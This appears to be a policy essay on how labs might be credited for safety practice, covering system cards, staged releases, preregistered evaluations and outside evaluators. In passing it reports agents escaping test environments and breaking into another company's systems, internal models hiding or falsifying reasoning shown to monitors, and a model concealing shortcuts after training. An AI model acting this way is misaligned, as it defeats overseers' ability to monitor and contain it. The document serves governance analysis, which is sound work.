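Published model cards still differ widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents for five leading model families and found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 described the most extensive safety testing, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised topics such as the model's environmental footprint. In a further sample of 100 model cards, technical topics appeared in more than 90%, but topics critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

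*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rated the coverage of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, in 186 reports that developers had published with their models. The scale ran from 0 for no mention of a topic to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64.

That comparison is harsh on developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies nearly always covered it, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. A fairer comparison is between releases from the same company. Meta reported its bias tests well for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines.

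Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies often run such tests only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. Interviewees said that labs test for it intensively because business customers fear being embarrassed by a model's output. Ten interviews is a small sample, but this is some of the most direct evidence that reputation can affect which tests a lab runs, not just what it documents.

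However, fear of embarrassment leads labs to work on the faults that customers notice. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, which users cannot see in a model's answers. A recognition scheme would have to make customers or recruits care about a neglected danger before labs would test for it.

### Seven claims from one system card

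The summary at the start of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the following claims about cybersecurity. An outsider could check some of them with an ordinary account, but checking others would require vetted access to Mythos 5.1 or a look at Anthropic's records.

| Claim | Could an outsider check it? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws | Yes | An ordinary account |
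| 2. Fable 5.1's safeguards are likelier to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model | Yes | Ordinary access to both models and a set of identical requests |
| 3. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card | With vetted access | Mythos 5.1, the tests and Anthropic's settings |
| 4. The new models have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any that Anthropic has released | Partly | The same, plus older models and an agreed way to combine the scores |
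| 5. They match or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests | No | The internal tests or their full results |
| 6. Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch | Only if someone saved results in June | Records from the launch and Anthropic's definition of a wrong block |
| 7. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a very serious way round Fable 5.1's safeguards | No | Records of how Anthropic searched and what others reported to it |

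The seventh claim is probably the most important for safety and one of the hardest to check. Outsiders could prove that the safeguards had a serious flaw by finding a critical jailbreak, but if they found none, they still would not know how hard Anthropic had looked for one.

Anthropic would earn a badge for publishing a card even if all seven claims were false. The first open data badges had a similar but milder weakness.

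A badge showing that a document's contents had been checked would require much more from both sides. A tester could probably settle the first two claims within a few days. Anthropic would have to grant vetted access and share its test settings for the third and fourth, and show someone its internal records in confidence for the rest.

Labs might also write more precisely if they expected someone to check their claims. Anthropic could add to its seventh claim how many hours testers spent, how it defines "critical", and how many less serious jailbreaks the testers found. Readers would learn more from these details even before anyone verified them.

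Yet a badge that rewarded only checkable statements could make a card worse. In the same summary, Anthropic raises its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low, because recent incidents have made it less certain. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify this judgement, but it is one of the most useful and least flattering statements in the summary. If including it made the badge harder to earn, Anthropic would have a reason to leave it out. Checkers would do better to let labs state such judgements and ask what evidence supports them.

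### What recognition can add to the law

California law already requires large developers to publish a report with each frontier model, so recognition for publishing one adds little incentive. The law also requires them to follow their own safety frameworks, and anyone can compare a framework with the report that should reflect it.

In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the model cards for the next three major releases, from June to September, including GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

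OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't cover loss of control. This gap matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

The Midas Project did not need access to any model to find that the tiers were missing, and its complaint became public within two weeks of Astra's release. A badge could be based on the same simple comparison, which would at least show that a card was complete by the lab's own rules. But the card could still be wrong, and a lab that had promised less would earn the badge more easily.

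Someone still has to check whether safety documentation is accurate. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's law relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify it. For this to work, the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, labs could deserve credit for letting independent testers check their documentation.

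Credit for simply publishing a card still makes sense where the law does not apply. Most open models fall below the law's threshold for computing power, and some widely used products have no card at all. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for cards for 14 popular image and video generators and found none for several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and sexual abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards they don't describe, but parents and schools have no way to know.

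Recognition could also make system cards easier to compare. Labs often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools and settings. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) criticises this inconsistency and offers trading cards as a solution. The trading cards cover 28 models from nine labs and let readers compare the models' safety evidence and spot gaps. There is no evidence yet that any lab has changed a system card in response. The trading card for GPT-6 Astra also shows how hard it is to shift attention away from capability, because the number at the top is a capability score of 99.

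## Staged release

Unlike improving a system card, staging a release requires a lab to change its launch and make some customers wait. The best-known early staged release was of a model that almost anyone could now outperform with free software.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and at first released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the second-smallest in May, the next in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, describes this staged release.

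Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention. The warning had made headlines, and the delay cost OpenAI no sales because it had no product yet. The episode still affects how people hear such warnings. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026, the American outlet The Blaze brought up GPT-2 so that readers could judge the new claim against the old one.

But OpenAI would not have needed nine months of research for a publicity stunt. It arranged for four universities and institutes to study the model. Researchers at one of them, Cornell, showed people fake news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. The researchers had picked the most readable samples, but a later test without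 hand-picking also found little difference between the two largest versions. These results suggested that releasing the largest version would add less danger than the release before it.

A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce consistently extremist text. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody doing it on any scale. It attributed the discussion to media attention after its own announcement, so its warning may have drawn the interest of some potential misusers. OpenAI also admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

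Solaiman and colleagues do not name a result that would have stopped the final release. They found it hard to weigh harms against benefits beforehand and called for better methods. OpenAI was also losing control of the timing, because students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could build one.

### What each stage should teach

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Labs that stage releases today usually keep the model on their own computers and gradually let more people use it.

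| Stage | Who uses the model | What the lab should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | What the model can do without safeguards, and whether it tries to get out |
| Staff use | Employees, on real work | How it behaves with access to company systems, and whether monitors notice when it misbehaves |
| Vetted access | Selected outside organisations | What experts can do with its dangerous abilities, and what needs fixing before others have them |
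| General access | Anyone with an account | Whether safeguards withstand determined attackers, and how often they block harmless requests |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes three of these stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

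One incident shows what a lab can learn before releasing a model. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

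Labs learn less about misuse from vetted access than it seems. They choose these users because they trust them, so a few weeks without misuse by banks and security firms shows very little about what criminals would do. To learn that, a lab has to hire people to attack the safeguards or wait for the public to try.

This stage is also meant to give others time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which security teams can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. The main benefit of this window is the repairs, which are useful even if the lab learns nothing new about its model.

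### Vetted access in 2026

Anthropic used the window in this way in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explains that the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple and Nvidia, and that their task was to harden their software against AI attacks.

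Anthropic had said that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Less than three months later, it launched a public version, Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. The safeguards had changed and now passed some questions to an older model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set them to catch too much rather than too little, "to release the model both safely and quickly", and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

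Anthropic planned from the start to let more organisations use Mythos, and it widened access in steps, expanding its verification programmes by November. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the September versions also addressed complaints about price and data sharing. A lab learns about both its risks and its customers from each stage, so an outsider may struggle to tell which led to a change.

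Another concern is that a thorough study of one model could easily come out after its replacement. Social research on a new system usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anthropic released a new pair of models 12 weeks after Fable 5 and another pair 10 weeks after that.

The US government intervened in some of the year's releases. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Neither company deserves much credit for caution that officials requested or imposed. The withdrawal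 did show that a lab can take back a released model if the lab hosts it.

OpenAI had more say over the release of Astra, its next major model. In August the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had them. It still decided to release Astra broadly, but at first it limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

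This followed a rule OpenAI had already written down. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and the word "sufficiently" leaves them a lot of discretion.

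### Why restraint is hard to reward

If no disaster follows a staged release, it is hard to tell whether the staging prevented one. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, which is what we would expect if delaying its release had worked, but also if the model had never been dangerous.

Judging labs by their safety records doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that a careless launch has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident and a careful one has a 5% chance. After one release, 90% of careless labs and 95% of careful labs will have clean records. After ten releases, about 35% of careless labs will still have clean records, while about 40% of careful labs will have had at least one serious incident. A prize for avoiding incidents would therefore go to many careless labs.

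Defensive programmes like Glasswing are a partial exception, because the partners can count the flaws they fix before the public gets access. But someone still has to estimate how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

Limited access can also benefit a lab commercially. Early partners get a head start on their competitors, and many are large companies that a lab would want as long-term customers. A model that only a few can use also sounds impressive. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. They had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and assure governments that their models were safe. Announcing that a model is too powerful for general use helps with both. The caution may still have been sincere, but these benefits make that hard to judge from the announcement.

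OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it was slowing Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says this testimony revealed that the committee had used its power. Those delays may have mattered as much as the one in August, but anyone judging labs by press coverage would have missed them.

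Rivals can also cancel out the benefit. Hours after the Pentagon cut back its use of Claude in the dispute over surveillance and weapons, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A lab that delays a model may likewise lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards. In that case, the delay costs the lab money without making anyone much safer.

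### Models that stay inside the company

Labs keep models to themselves for many reasons, so withholding a model should not earn recognition automatically, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). It did not present withholding Model 2 as a sacrifice.

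An internal model can also do harm outside the company. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞. Internal use is in some ways more dangerous than public use, because models in training haven't finished their safety training and researchers may run them at a scale no customer would. OpenAI says it once set 10,000 agents to work on a single math problem. Once staff start using a model for their jobs, it can also reach the internet and the company's chat system and source code.

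*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. By November, they said, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, others wanted to stop training them, and several feared that executives would put profits first.

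The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't judge from the article how common these doubts are. Both companies' replies were fairly candid. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

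Mills also reports that, according to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. This affects every stage of a release, because it makes good behaviour in a small trial weak grounds for moving to a larger one.

Labs' public rules don't fully cover internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI has since argued for much earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Recognition for restraint should also cover how labs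 train and use models before release. Otherwise a lab could earn praise for withholding a model from the public while giving that model free access to the lab's own computers.

### Open weights and the value of openness

Researchers have learned from open science to admire people who share their work, and an AI company that publishes a model's weights benefits from that admiration. Developers build products on the model, academics cite it, and people who have never paid the company learn its name. DeepSeek was little known outside the field until January 2025, when it published the weights of its R1 model and became famous around the world. R1's low cost and strong results also contributed to that fame. The company has kept its prestige despite a failing safety grade from the Future of Life Institute.

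This puts two kinds of good conduct in conflict. Published weights can't be recalled, and anyone can remove their safeguards. The Middlebury group needed only a copy of GPT-2 and some extremist texts to change what the model wrote. Holding the weights back for a while may also fail, because they can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service launched.

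The case for open weights is also strong. Outside researchers can study a model without asking permission, and a company can't cut them off for publishing an embarrassing result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that people can adapt open models to languages with too little text to train one from scratch. Vetted access tends to favour big organisations, and it lets a few companies decide who may use the most powerful tools. Openness can also help with defence. The makers of Grover, another early text generator, found that it was good at spotting its own fake news, so they argued for releasing such models. OpenAI replied that releasing a model also makes misuse possible, and that no detector is perfect.

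Whether it is safe to publish a model's weights depends on the model. Nine months of monitoring gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to publish GPT-2, and the Brown students had already released a similar model. It would be reckless to publish a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself before most of those systems have been fixed. A sensible award could therefore give credit for publishing weights after a period of hosted access had revealed no serious danger, or once equally capable weights were already available and one more copy would add little risk. Unlike one transparency scorecard, it would not give credit for open weights alone.

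### What could earn credit

Outsiders can't see the harm a lab avoided, so they would do better to reward how it decided whether to widen access. The lab could publish its criteria before the first stage begins, much as a researcher preregisters a study. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already recommends that labs set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause deployment if the promised safeguards aren't ready.

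Useful criteria would be specific enough that a lab could fail to meet them. For example, a lab might promise to open a model to everyone only after independent testers had spent 500 hours attacking its safeguards without getting help with a working cyberattack, and after its early partners had fixed the most serious flaws the model had found. The lab would also say what would make it narrow access again. Readers would then know what the lab had committed to, even if a particular test might not be good grounds for the decision.

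Labs should get credit for following their release criteria, whether or not they end up delaying. A company that meets its criteria and launches on time has done what it promised, like a researcher who follows the plan in a registered report and gets dull results. If only delays earned praise, labs would have a reason to announce release dates they never meant to keep.

The lab could also publish an account of what each stage changed. OpenAI's description of the September escape is a good example because it shows when monitors noticed the problem, when staff stopped the job much later, and what barriers OpenAI added afterwards. A similar account of the two delays Kolter mentioned would let people judge what his committee achieved. If a stage changed nothing, the lab should say so. That could mean the model was safe, but if it happens with every release, the early stages are probably for show.

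Some details would have to stay secret, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. A neutral body could see them in confidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic's decision to leave the UK's AI Security Institute out of its September testing shows how much power a lab has without such a board. That power is valuable, and anyone could check that a lab had given it up.

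## Disclosure of evaluation results

A lab that publishes its release criteria in advance still controls most of the evidence. It can choose easy tests, stop too soon when trying to get a model to do something dangerous, or publish only the runs that look best. Suppose a model is exactly at a danger threshold, so its score falls below the threshold by chance in half of all test runs. A lab that runs the test once gets a reassuring result half the time, while a lab that runs it three times and reports only the lowest score gets a reassuring result seven times in eight.

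Journals created registered reports to stop researchers from selecting results in this way, and a lab could adapt the format for its safety tests.

### A test plan approved in advance

The lab would first write a plan for each dangerous ability it meant to test. In it, the lab would specify the tests, the model version, whether the model's safeguards would be off, and how hard testers would try to draw out its best performance (known as elicitation). The lab would also specify which results would count as dangerous and what it would do if it found them.

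An outside panel would review the plan before testing began. It could ask for harder tests or a clearer threshold, much as stage 1 reviewers ask for a larger sample. After the panel approved the plan, the lab would deposit a dated copy and promise to publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they were. The lab would list every departure from the plan in its final report, and the panel would compare the report with the deposited plan.

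An approved plan for the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 might have set the threshold for danger at 6 out of 10. No report in the exercise scored above 3. Critics could still have called a threshold of 6 too high, but Anthropic could not have quietly raised it after seeing the scores.

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. Workshops at a computer vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 asked authors to submit proposals without results. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments before the authors ran them. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that early feedback should be especially useful in this field because experiments use so much expensive computing power. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted questions that NLP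 researchers could answer before starting a study. Others have since debated whether the field should require preregistration, as in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023). No major AI conference seems to have made registered reports a normal way to publish.

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance, which the company's board was supposed to approve. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

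Anthropic has since made a narrower promise of this kind. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find flaws, and the method had to do at least as well as all of them combined. Anthropic also said in advance how it would make the comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but readers can at least check the result against the original wording.

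No lab appears to have let outsiders approve both the tests and the thresholds before it tested a frontier model.

### Where the comparison with journals breaks down

A lab keeps training its model while the tests are running, so the model changes during the study in a way that a psychologist's participants don't. Testers also discover better ways to elicit an ability, and it would be foolish to ignore these methods because the plan was already final. The panel could allow amendments, as journals do, if the lab filed each one before seeing the results it affected.

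Time is a bigger obstacle. Journals often take months to review a plan, and by then a lab may have released its next model. Some tests are also slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A panel could save time by approving one plan for several successive models.

A rigid threshold can also be misleading when the evidence is mixed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) accepts that labs may have good reasons to weigh all their results together. It suggests that a lab publicly preregister a set of results that would indicate more risk than it expected. The lab could still revise its interpretation later, but readers could see that it had done so.

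Publishing some results would help people misuse the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that lets a lab withhold sensitive details from the public if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The lab then prints a statement from that body in its report. The same body could hold the sealed parts of a test plan, which would also keep the test questions out of future training data.

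The reward is the hardest part to copy, because no panel controls a lab's releases as a journal controls publication. A lab with a bad result may have to delay a launch, and the panel can't compensate it for the delay. If the lab abandons the plan, the panel can only object. A preapproved test plan would therefore depend on the lab's willingness to follow it even when that is inconvenient.

### How safety frameworks changed

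Labs have already made promises of this kind in their safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. Anthropic says its framework led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its framework during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tasks. It had also left basic elicitation methods out of some tests, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

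Few authors in the audit of preregistration badges were as open about departing from their plans as Anthropic was about departing from its framework. But the new version of the framework also relaxed some of the rules that Anthropic had not followed. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check it.

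Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped what the company had described as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The old framework had also required strong protection against governments stealing the weights of more advanced models. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

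Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has a large lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. The same promise applies if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't match their safeguards.

The company gave three main reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly. And if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

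Williams and Freund also fault the old framework for giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They add that the pause was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. All four leading American labs have weakened their pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios reported that the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this "moving the goalposts".

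The charge applies particularly well to one detail of Anthropic's change. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. This is like a psychologist changing a hypothesis as the data come in. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered much of what it would have had to tell the public if the model had crossed the lower threshold.

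Williams and Freund were critical at first but decided that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of the new framework, but it also means that anyone who praised Anthropic for its pause commitment before 2026 was rewarding it for something it might never have done.

Nine months later Anthropic did pause, though no pledge required it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A lab can evidently show restraint without a written rule, but outsiders can't tell whether a pause has ended too early unless the lab says what would end it.

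Anthropic has revised the framework four more times since February, and its policy page links to marked-up copies that show each change. Researchers who preregister a study seldom make their edits so easy to follow. Still, five revisions in five months make it hard for readers to predict what the lab will do next year.

### What model reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society while developing STREAM, a checklist. The first version covers standardised question sets on chemistry and biology. Its criteria include whether a report gives a sample question, identifies the exact model tested, describes the elicitation, compares the model with human experts, and specifies what evidence would have changed the conclusion. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a lab could do well with a poor test if it described the test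 clearly.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had chosen companies that were already among the most open. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven.

| Model report | Criteria met at least partly, for a single test |
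|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

A missing detail can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which each question had a single correct answer. When the test's makers used the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. Still, readers of the report had no warning that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

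Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, readers who saw only Google's comparison missed the more worrying one with experts.

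None of the three reports stated concretely which results would have changed the lab's conclusion. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how they combined. Later work found similar gaps in the safety frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 10% on how precisely it defined its method of modelling risks and zero on having a way to respond to unexpected dangers that testers find.

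Three reports on one kind of risk are a small and now old sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Encouragingly, they found that at least one lab had already gone some way towards meeting 16 of the 23 criteria. The other labs could copy much of this with little effort, for instance by looking up a published human score. Scorecards have led companies to make this kind of improvement. A lab would probably need a stronger reason to disclose what result would have made it hold back a model.

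### What outside evaluators add

Readers can use a checklist to spot missing numbers, but they usually need to see the lab's records to find wrong ones. METR had access to such records when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research. In its review, published in May, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and vague to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

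METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so its review seems to have improved the report as well as checked it.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A doubling mattered because Anthropic's framework had used it as a danger threshold in February.

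METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would not have known how close the judgment about the threshold was.

Evaluators can't always share the evidence for their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, but they know whether its findings depend on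 it.

METR is funded by donations, but labs have given it free access to their models, and its dependence on their cooperation has affected its work. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the final publication, but each could withdraw partway through without METR disclosing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant.

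Companies have the right to leave silently. If they can do so after seeing bad results, the published assessments will look better than the full set, which is the problem registered reports were meant to solve. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. Its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), said that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An evaluator with that access could approve a test plan in advance and would notice if the lab ran a test five times but reported only one of the results.

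### What candour earns

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published unflattering findings about their own models in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

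Google described a training error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October. The company had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed them less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Two of the three companies now face legal trouble. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' break-in to another company's systems (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and entered other people's systems.

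The authorities seem to be responding to harm, or the risk of it, more than to disclosure, although a lab's lawyers might conclude that disclosure is dangerous. California's complaint alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, and the company whose systems the agents entered could have made the incident public even if the lab had not. Google's finding involved no outside victim, and no lawsuit or investigation seems to have followed. Three companies are too few to be sure of this pattern.

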